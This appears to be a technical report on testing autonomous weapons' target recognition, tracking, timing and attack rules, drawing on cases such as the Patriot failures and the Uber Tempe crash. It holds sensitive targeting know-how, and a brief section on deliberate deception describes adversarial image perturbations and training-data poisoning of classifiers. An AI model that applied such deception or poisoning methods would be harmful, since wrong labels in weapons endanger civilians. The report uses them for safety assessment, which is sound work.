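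| Minimum score | Military vehicles found, of 20 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 980 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19 | 147 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

At the highest setting, the drone misses 12 of the 20 military vehicles, and one in five of its alarms is still false. A developer who reports only one row has decided for the commander how many misses to accept for each false alarm avoided.

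The share of alarms that are correct depends on the mix of vehicles as well as the software. In a test with 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, the first classifier would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On the road, with the same two error rates, only 27 per cent would be. An evaluator therefore needs the two rates separately and has to apply them to the traffic expected where the weapon will fly. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because software that never flags anything would classify 98 per cent of the vehicles on that road correctly.

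The rarity of real targets has already contributed to deaths. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a US Defense Science Board review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat, against 41,000 aircraft flights. Losing one jet in about 20,000 flights would look excellent in a test report, but the batteries shot down two friendly jets while facing only nine missile attacks.

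That rate is only a rough lower limit, since many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a Patriot. The Tornado's identification signal also failed to reach the battery, whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot used fixed rules written by engineers, not a trained network, but the calculation for rare targets is the same for both.

### Whether a score of 90 means 90 per cent

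A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. To check this, an evaluator runs the software on pictures that people have labelled independently, sorts the detections into groups by score, and counts the correct ones in each group. An overconfident classifier might produce these results from 1,000 detections:

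| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 300 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.70–0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.95 | 75% |

The gaps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. Weighting each by its share of the detections gives an average of

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17

which engineers call the expected calibration error. For a weapon, the last row matters more than the average, because a drone with a high threshold acts only on detections in that row. The row also needs enough pictures. With 20 detections instead of 400, chance alone could easily move the 75 per cent by nearly 20 points in either direction.

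A good calibration result doesn't cover misses, because an object the software never detected has no score. It also doesn't mean the software can pick out targets. Since 2 per cent of the vehicles on the example road are military, a program that gave every vehicle a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones are military.

Calibration also depends on the mix of vehicles, in a way that is easy to work out. Take a classifier that is calibrated on the test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is military. On the road the ratio of military to civilian vehicles is 20 to 980 instead of 1 to 1, so

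new odds = 9 × (20 ÷ 980) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16 per cent. This assumes that the vehicles themselves look the same in both places. If they also look different, even this correction is unreliable.

Some newer detectors let a user type in a list of objects to look for, and their scores change with the wording of that list. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) reports that different keywords changed the scores on the same image, which made it hard to set a minimum score. If a crew can edit the list before launch, the calibration check has to cover every list they may use.

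The best-known case of false confidence is a US Air Force experiment from 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December of that year, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account. Developers trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". If its wrong labels scored around 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have let nearly all of them through.

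Simpson's account doesn't specify how many images the test used, whether the 25 per cent counts misses, or how the 90 per cent was calculated. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change caused the poor performance. A 2026 retelling in Air Force Times describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original describes only a switch to a second sensor in a test. The test is a useful warning about viewing angles, but it provides little evidence about the performance of software in use five years later.

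### Why labels go wrong

It is hard to get many pictures of military vehicles, especially an enemy's. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used 24 training pictures for each of 15 vehicle types. With so few, the pictures may never show a type from behind or with its hatches open. Mistakes in the human labels cause further errors, and a test may not reveal them. If the same person labelled T-72 tanks as T-90s in both the training and test pictures, the test will count the classifier's mistake as correct.

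Software can also learn the background instead of the object. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' tests, a large 2024 model labelled a tank "boat" in a picture degraded by rain. Its written explanation mentioned the curved hull and the surrounding water. That explanation fits the error but may not give its true cause. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, warn that software can give plausible explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answer. A better check is to show the model the same tank on dry ground and see whether the label changes.

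Project Maven's software, trained on many pictures of deserts, had similar trouble in Ukraine. According to the US advocacy group ARI, it was supposed to help follow refugees after the Russian invasion but was of little use until satellites had taken new training pictures of the country.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, suspect a similar effect in newer models. Internet pictures show each dog breed in many places, whereas the surroundings in pictures of military vehicles vary little. They examined how a recent model represents images internally and found that it grouped dogs clearly by breed, but grouped vehicles from three Ukrainian war videos more by video than by type.

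A classifier may mislabel an object that is partly hidden. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of military vehicle pictures with grey shapes and measured how often software still identified the vehicle type correctly. One model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when solid bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, and 60 points when thin streaks imitating rain covered the same area. The streaks break up every part of the vehicle, whereas the large gaps between bars leave whole wheels and turrets visible. An evaluator who has tested the software only on vehicles half hidden behind walls therefore knows little about how well it will classify vehicles seen through leaves.

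A label can fit the picture and still be wrong about the object. An inflatable decoy, for example, is designed to look like a tank. Armies and businesses also buy the same trucks and pickups, so a military truck may differ from a civilian one only in its paint or number plate, or in nothing visible. More training pictures cannot fix this when pictures of the two vehicles are identical.

The object may also belong to none of the software's classes. Some classifiers divide a total score of 1 among their labels, so one with only the labels "tank", "truck" and "bus" has to label a combine harvester as one of these, possibly with a high score. Others score each label separately and can score all of them low. Ranasinghe and colleagues saw this in a detector called YOLO-World, which placed boxes correctly around unfamiliar vehicles but gave them scores of a few hundredths or thousandths. ARI writes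 that software outside its training conditions will produce confident, wrong answers. The Air Force program apparently did, but YOLO-World's low scores would have led to missed detections instead. An evaluator can find out how a particular system fails by testing it on farm machinery, fire engines and other objects not on its list.

### What a picture of a person leaves out

Finding people in images is one of the easier tasks. In Liezenga and colleagues' tests, people who appeared large in the picture were the only category in which any detector scored above 60 on the strict measure. Every detector scored at least 58 in that category before further training. The shape of a body is visible, and two people checking the same picture will usually agree on whether the label is right.

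"Combatant" describes a person's legal status. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the law of armed conflict as requiring attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who fires a mortar in the morning and mends a roof in the afternoon may be a lawful target first and protected later, in the same clothes. Carrying a rifle doesn't prove that someone is a lawful target, since guards and farmers carry them too. The law also protects army medics, who wear much the same uniform as the soldiers nearby.

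A surrender signal may last a few seconds. At 100 metres, the example camera described earlier records about 11 pixels per metre, so a raised hand is about one pixel wide. Closer pictures help, but a person with raised arms may also be waving to a friend or climbing a wall. A man who lies still may be wounded, dead, asleep or taking cover. A human observer often can't tell either, but can wait, ask on the radio or shout.

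To train software to recognise combatants, a developer needs correctly labelled pictures, but nobody can tell whether someone is a combatant just by looking. Labellers will probably rely on uniforms and weapons instead, and the software will learn to recognise those. If the same labellers prepare the test, the software's high score will seem to show that it recognises combatants when it only shows that it recognises uniforms and weapons. A larger model trained and tested on the same labels would have the same problem.

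Narrower labels may still be useful as reasons to hold fire. Software could learn to detect raised hands or a red cross, and a weapon could break off its attack when either is detected. But failing to detect a red cross would not make a person a target, and the separate legal rule on doubt applies to the decision to attack. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles published up to 2023, reports that attempts to turn the laws of war into software had mostly failed because of the complexity.

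The status of a building can be just as hard to see. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to Air Force Times. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Former officials blamed outdated information that people had supplied. Satellite pictures showed the wall, but a wall isn't enough to identify the building behind it as a school, as the school's own website did.

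### Recognising military vehicles in unfamiliar settings

Models have become much better at recognising military vehicles in clear pictures. Van Woerden and colleagues tested CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned pictures and can then match a new picture to a list of names without further training. The test covered 18 types of military vehicle, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Three original CLIP models were right on 31 to 35 per cent of the pictures, and the best newer model was right on 88.5 per cent. Most of the pictures came from public sources and showed a centred vehicle in good detail, so they resemble a weapon's view only near the end of its flight.

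Alblas and colleagues tested one of the newer models on 289 pictures of vehicles cut out of three videos from Ukraine. People had already drawn boxes around the vehicles, so the model only had to name them. It was right on 81 per cent of the pictures from the first video, 45 per cent from the second, which had poor picture quality, and 88 per cent from the third. An average over all the pictures would have hidden the drop in the second video, though three videos are too few to establish how often such drops would occur.

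The same researchers built a tool that automatically finds weak spots like this. It groups test pictures by their surroundings and has another model describe each group. On dog pictures, it found a small group of blurry images on which a classifier was right only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent overall. On the military pictures, its groups mostly matched the separate videos, which an evaluator could already have identified from the file names.

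Finding the vehicles is harder than classifying them. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight detector families on 3,316 images from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway. The videos are private, so no detector could have been trained on them. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on the lenient measure. For objects seen from the air with an area below 32 by 32 pixels, no detector scored above 10 on the strict measure. The ten-pixel car in the earlier examples is well below that size.

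Further training on civilian drone pictures from Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9. The researchers concluded that developers still need training pictures from the military setting. But all their aerial test images came from the French site and all their ground test images from the Norwegian one, so the opposite results may be due to the viewing angle, the place or both.

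Stein and colleagues trained a detector on vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on real pictures of seven vehicle types, first plain and then covered with branches, nets or special fabric. With camouflage, the score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The vehicles were close and mostly still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test included the Leopard 2 and the T-90, and confusing the two can be deadly when they are on opposing sides.

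The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on plain ones. Covering parts of the training pictures with black bars instead raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. Artificial branches raised the score on real branches from 54.1 to 74.2. But for the special fabric, which the generator drew badly, the average score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, until the researchers adjusted the generator with 14 real examples. A developer who claims to have trained for camouflage therefore needs to report a separate result for each kind, and the enemy may still change its camouflage after the test.

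Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, that large models trained on very varied pictures cope better with unfamiliar settings, but that performance still drops sharply where training pictures are scarce. Several studies they cite found that variety in artificial pictures helps more than realism, and that adding even a few real pictures helps a great deal. Nobody has fully explained why. Unfamiliar settings also cause problems for non-military detectors. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists road layout, lighting and camera angle among the changes that degrade detectors of ordinary vehicles in aerial images.

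Reports from the front are consistent with the laboratory results but much vaguer. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. He gave no figure for false alarms.

### What a small onboard computer costs

The most accurate models are often too large for a cheap drone. Van Woerden and colleagues' best model has 1.88 billion adjustable numbers, and the smallest in the same family has 90 million. The small model identified 70.5 per cent of the clear pictures correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent for the large one, so it made about two and a half times as many mistakes. It also lost more of its accuracy when parts of the picture were hidden. Averaged over all five kinds and all amounts of cover, the small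 model kept 56 per cent of its accuracy on clear pictures, and the large one kept 77 per cent.

Size is only a rough guide to speed. Liezenga and colleagues also found that bigger detectors did better, but they reported the number of adjustable values because they had no comparable measurements of running time. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were too slow for real-time use. They suggest using large models to train small specialised ones, which would move some of the computing from the drone to the developer's office.

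Limited computing power can also force a drone to discard detail. Liezenga and colleagues ran every detector on images of 640 by 640 pixels. If a drone shrinks a 1,280 by 720 image to 640 pixels wide, a ten-pixel car becomes a five-pixel one. The drone could keep the detail by cutting the image into pieces, but it would need four of them. At thirty images a second, it would have about eight milliseconds to process each piece.

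Much of the research on robustness may not apply to drones. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that most studies of detectors in unfamiliar settings use two-stage designs, which are generally too slow to compete with YOLO on live video. Developers also often store a network's numbers less precisely to make it run faster, which can shift its scores. The threshold and calibration checks therefore have to be run on the compressed network, using the computer the drone will carry.

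### Deliberate deception

An enemy may try to cause wrong labels. Image classifiers are vulnerable to this partly because they use patterns that people don't notice. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research in which classifiers reliably mislabeled pictures after changes too slight for a casual observer to see. The patterns often help the classifier label ordinary pictures too. Developers can train software to ignore them, but this makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures.

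An enemy can also deceive software by altering physical objects. ARI cites experiments in which small marks on a stop sign led software to read it as a speed limit. It also describes poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training pictures before the weapon exists, so that the finished software consistently mislabels certain objects. Ordinary tests may not reveal this, particularly if the test pictures came from the same corrupted source. Whoever approves the weapon therefore needs to know where the pictures came from and who could have changed them.

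Adding random noise to the test pictures is a poor way to check how a classifier will hold up against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work in which a deliberate search exposed failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. An independent team can run such a search under controlled conditions, with time and access similar to what a capable enemy might have. Its findings should be kept separate from the ordinary error rates. If a classifier mislabels one civilian truck in a hundred by accident, we can't infer from that rate how often it will do so once someone has worked out how to cause the mistake.

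## Checking tracking and timing between recognition and attack

Even when a classifier labels a truck correctly in one image, the tracker can link it to a different vehicle in the next, or wrongly predict where it will be when the drone arrives. The tracker's estimate is also slightly out of date by the time the weapon acts on it.

### How separate sightings become a track

*Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) surveys the most common tracking method, which repeats one cycle for every image. The tracker predicts where each known object should now appear, usually by assuming that the object has kept its speed and direction. It compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes and pairs them to minimize the total mismatch. It then uses each paired detection to correct its estimate of that object's position and speed.

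A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or a false alarm, so most trackers confirm a track only after several sightings in a row. If a track has no matching detection, the tracker keeps it for a set number of images, during which its position is only a prediction.

Small objects are hard to track because a small position error greatly reduces the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes. Suppose the two boxes are the same size but offset sideways by five pixels. If they are 80 pixels wide, they share 75 of the 85 pixels they span, an overlap of 0.88. If they are 10 pixels wide, the overlap is only 0.33. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui et al., 2026) describes a tracker that rejects overlaps below 0.35, so a five-pixel error could make it lose the smaller object. Trackers therefore often compare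 appearance as well, but when a car passes behind a tree, its box contains part of the tree. In the same study, matching by appearance alone caused more confusion between vehicles than matching by overlap alone.

### When a track jumps or outlives its target

Researchers count an identity switch each time a tracker gives a different track number to an object it has already tracked. Chou and colleagues ran six trackers with the same detector on 20 drone videos of traffic and counted between 139 and 941 switches per tracker. ByteTrack had the fewest, but in a separate video of cars passing under a bridge, it gave new numbers to all three vehicles the researchers were watching.

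ByteTrack also did badly when the camera moved sharply. In *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 trackers on videos from a drone that turned, climbed and zoomed, and ByteTrack made 3,136 switches, the second-highest total. They note that older drone videos, including the set Chou and colleagues used, come mostly from hovering or slow flight. A good score on such videos is weak evidence that a tracker will work on a drone diving at a target.

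The count also combines two errors that an evaluator needs to count separately, because their consequences are very different. If the tracker gives the same truck a new number, the weapon has lost its target and can search again. If the tracker gives the truck's number to a bus beside it, the weapon may keep steering without detecting the switch, and the bus may be labelled "military truck".

Tracks are most likely to jump between objects that are close together, and similar appearance adds to the problem. Trucks in a convoy meet both conditions. In *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026), which tracked small drones by laser, tracks never switched between drones that stayed more than five metres apart, but several switched when one drone hid another. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that look-alike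 objects sometimes led its tracker to an "incorrect but visually plausible" position.

A tracker can also make errors when its target is hidden. Chou and colleagues' tracker deletes a track after 30 images without a sighting. At 30 images a second, that takes one second, in which a truck moving at 15 metres a second would travel 15 metres. If the truck stops behind a bridge instead, the tracker keeps predicting its movement and can assign its track to another vehicle that emerges at the predicted place. Keeping tracks longer loses fewer targets but makes this error more likely. Because the limit is a number of images, a slower computer that processes ten a second would keep the track for three seconds. The developer should therefore state the limit in seconds and whether the weapon may attack a position that is only predicted.

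A tracker that handles hidden objects better does not necessarily make fewer switches. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) found that in two videos, one tracker that copes with hidden pedestrians made the most switches of any tracker tested.

### Finding a position from stored pictures

If the weapon is allowed to attack only inside a set area, it also has to track its own position. Where jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can compare its camera's view with stored satellite or aerial pictures.

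*SatFix* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimated a drone's position within a 630-metre square from a single slanting view. Half the errors were larger than 46 metres, and only 17 per cent were under 10 metres. Nine views cut the median error to 22 metres. The views were computer renderings from Google Earth, so the test did not include the smoke or motion blur of a real flight. With errors this large, a drone whose estimated position is 40 metres inside its permitted area may well be outside it.

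*OrthoTrack* (2026), which follows the drone's position continuously, achieved errors of less than a metre against public aerial photographs. Its worst failures came when the camera pointed more than 70 degrees from straight down, because it then saw the fronts of buildings while the stored pictures showed roofs. A drone 100 metres up must point its camera about 78 degrees from straight down to see a truck 500 metres away. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) also found larger errors around tall buildings, and linked further errors to differences in season and lighting.

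War also changes the ground. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, simulated a drone that had to reach a known goal from an unknown starting point with an outdated map. A method that considered many possible positions succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts when the landscape had only aged, and in 60 per cent after disasters had destroyed buildings. The success rate of a method that committed to one estimate fell from 51 to 8 per cent. Such a drone can fly the right route from the wrong starting point while, as the researchers write, "nothing in the system registers the error". Detours to look for landmarks did not help.

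A real drone would probably do better than these success rates, because the researchers deliberately withheld the motion-sensor data it would normally use to estimate its position. Matching can also correct a position error while landmarks survive. In a real flight described in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), the team started the drone's position estimate 32 metres off, and the software cut the error to about 4 metres once the drone had observed some trees. An assessor should check that the weapon's estimated position error grows when the ground no longer matches the map, and that the weapon can't attack when that estimated error is large.

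### What a delay costs

Between an image and the drone's response, the camera has to send the picture, the software has to detect and track the object, and the controls have to move. The distance flown in that time is

distance = speed × delay

A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 30 × 0.2 = 6 metres during a delay of 200 milliseconds. A truck crossing its path at 15 metres a second moves 3 metres sideways in the same time. If the delay is constant and known, the software can correct for it by predicting this movement. If the software corrects for 100 milliseconds but the actual delay is 200, half of the movement remains uncorrected.

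Developers often quote the number of images processed per second, which doesn't measure how old each result is. A factory may finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build, and a drone's computer may produce 30 results a second that are each 200 milliseconds old. Chou and colleagues' trackers processed between 29 and 90 images a second, but on a powerful desktop graphics card. Their own tracker also needs three matches in a row to confirm a new track. That takes about a tenth of a second (3 metres of flight) at 30 images a second, and three times as long (about 9 metres) at ten images a second.

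The average processing time can be low even if a few images take long enough to matter. If 99 images take 100 milliseconds each and one takes 600, the average is 105 milliseconds. The drone flies about 3 metres in that time, but 18 metres while it processes the slow image. Slow images are likely when many objects are in view, which is also when a track is most likely to jump from one object to another.

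Unsynchronised clocks also cause errors. If a drone is turning at 30 degrees a second and the clocks in its camera and motion sensor are 50 milliseconds apart, the software combines the picture with a heading that is wrong by 1.5 degrees. At a range of 500 metres, this shifts the target's calculated position by 13 metres.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery nearby did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's timekeeping.

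After the Patriot's radar detected something like a Scud, its computer predicted where the object should appear next and processed echoes only from that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the 24-bit value was too small by about one part in a million, or 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths, so

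3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and after about 20 the target would have been outside the gate. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres, still enough to point the radar's search at the wrong place.

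The rounding error alone should have been harmless. To predict a missile's movement, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference. Skeel explains that when programmers adapted the Patriot to faster missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error remained in the difference. Because a partial improvement made the weapon worse, a change to one part of the software is a reason to test the whole chain again.

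On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Officials said the system would lose a Scud when the shift reached 50 per cent. At that rate, this would happen after 20 hours, but GAO found that the Army did not use the data to work this out. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

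Army officials blamed the correction's late delivery on wartime transport. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, argues that specialists had not given it priority because they thought such long running times unlikely. Both explanations may be true. Restarting the Patriot battery took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres. That might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

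At Dhahran, a Patriot system failed to stop an incoming missile, whereas the Patriots that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 attacked the wrong objects. A one-hour trial of the Dhahran system would have shown a shift of only seven metres. A small drone may fly for only half an hour, but if its computer has been on for days in a launch container, the trial has to include those days.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

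On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
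| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her about 107 metres away. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It usually predicted that the new object would stay still. If she kept the label of vehicle or bicycle for longer, it predicted that she would follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

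The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then took no action for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during the pause. Even without the pause, it could not have stopped in time, because it needed about 27 metres at the hardest braking its software allowed and had about 22. Braking would still have reduced the force of the impact, but the design permitted emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision. The car was travelling at about 63 kilometres an hour just before it hit her.

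A safety operator sat in the driver's seat but was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped. The system logged no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the chain of errors occurred without a fault. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the pause. In the company's simulation, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation result is encouraging, but engineers who know how an accident happened can make sure the new software handles it. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking, though it was now testing at up to 25 miles an hour instead of 45.

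Copying Uber's correction into a weapon unchanged could be dangerous. The weapon should keep its record of an object's movement when the object's label changes, because it is still the same object. But permission to attack should end when the label changes, so that a new label from closer range can still cancel the attack.

### What carries over from self-driving cars

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026) argues that weapons will share many of the problems of self-driving cars. She divides self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into possible false detections (50 per cent), unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning mistakes (7 per cent).

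The cause of the largest share of crashes is inferred. In these crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a self-driving car that had braked hard, apparently for no reason. Only about 30 per cent of crashes between human drivers are of this kind, so the higher share among self-driving cars is suspicious, but a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also be hit from behind. The percentages also don't give a crash rate per kilometre, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for a weapon.

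One of Cummings's cases is close to the tracking problem. In San Francisco in 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her, then dragged her about six metres as it moved to the kerb. No sensor covered the space under the car. Trackers keep a record of objects they can't currently see, so Cummings is too general when she writes that the software "forgot" the pedestrian because computer vision has no memory. But whatever record the software kept did not stop the car from moving. A weapon could likewise lose track of a person who steps behind a wall beside its target.

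Cummings's argument for physical testing applies well to autonomous weapons. Developers of self-driving cars had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, but the two larger categories of error appeared only when the cars drove on real roads. Simulations contain the problems that their designers thought of. Cummings recommends that governments build test ranges and share results, which car companies have been reluctant to do.

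The comparison between cars and drones is weaker in other ways. A car can often stop when its software is uncertain, though stopping in traffic has its own risks. A drone in flight has to keep moving, return or come down. Cummings points out that self-driving cars still depend on remote human operators, whom a jammed weapon cannot reach. Uber's car also had laser, radar and 11 cameras on a route it had already mapped, and nobody was trying to deceive it. A good safety record for cars would therefore be weak evidence that a cheap drone is safe.

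The effect of a delay also depends on which action it postpones. Uber's pause was dangerous because it postponed the action meant to prevent harm. A pause before an attack can allow time for another look, although the weapon travels 30 metres each second at the speed used above, and a defensive weapon may not have a second to spare. A pause before breaking off an attack is more like Uber's.

### Records an assessor needs

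To find errors like these, an assessor needs to know what the weapon had calculated at each moment. Every image and motion reading should carry a timestamp from one shared clock, showing when the sensor captured it. A timestamp added when the data reaches the computer leaves out the delay on the way. Every later stage should record when it received its input and when it produced its output. Even in the detailed Tempe record, a slight communication delay left the NTSB unable to tell whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel.

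The track history should include every label and score, and mark each position as observed or predicted. It should also show when a track started, jumped to another object or ended, and the estimated error in the drone's own position. An assessor can then count the jumps by comparing the history with an independent record of the test, such as satellite positions from the target vehicles. The independent record is needed because the weapon's own record won't show jumps that the software didn't detect.

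Recording has to be part of the design. The Patriot had no internal recorder, and American commanders did not use external recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, and the data revealed the drift. A drone that explodes destroys its own memory, so test flights need an unarmed version with the same software and a recorder that survives the landing.

The developer should report both the average and the longest measured delay between capturing an image and moving the controls. The tests should use the drone's own computer when it is hot and has been running for as long as it will in service, with dozens of vehicles in the drone's view. The longest possible delay may not occur in testing, so the software also needs a maximum age for the images it acts on. The assessor can check this limit by delaying an image past the limit during an unarmed flight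 and seeing whether the drone continues its simulated attack.

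## Checking the attack decision and the fuze

A weapon that has tracked a vehicle correctly can still go wrong when the attack rule in its software commits it to a strike, or when the fuze sets off the warhead. If the rule accepts a bus as a tank, a fuze that works perfectly will kill the passengers, but if the rule picks a real tank and the fuze fails, a live warhead is left beside the road. An impact fuze can't correct the software's choice because it responds to the collision, whether the weapon hits a bus or a tank.

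### Acting on one image or on several

The simplest attack rule commits the weapon as soon as one image produces a permitted label above the minimum score. Suppose the classifier mislabels a particular tractor as a tank in one image out of a thousand. At thirty images a second, the drone examines the tractor 300 times in ten seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong label would be

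1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

An error rate of one in a thousand would therefore give the tractor about a one-in-four chance of being attacked. Requiring three target labels in a row before attacking would cut that chance to less than one in a million.

That second figure is far too optimistic, because errors in successive images from one camera are not independent. Three images span less than a tenth of a second, in which a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers at most 3 metres. From 500 metres away, the tractor looks almost the same in all three, lit from the same side and with its loader arm still resembling a gun barrel. If the arm misled the classifier once, it will probably do so again. If 2 per cent of the tractors in an area look like this from the air, a weapon that requires three matching labels will attack them, and one that requires thirty may too.

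Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of independent observations. When software averages n scores whose errors have a correlation of r,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.9, thirty images are equivalent to 30 ÷ 27.1, or about 1.1, independent ones. An assessor can check for correlated errors in recorded test flights by finding every wrongly labelled image and counting how often the next image is also wrongly labelled. If 5 per cent of all images are wrongly labelled, but the rate is 90 per cent for images that follow a mistake, requiring two consecutive images to agree reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 0.25 per cent.

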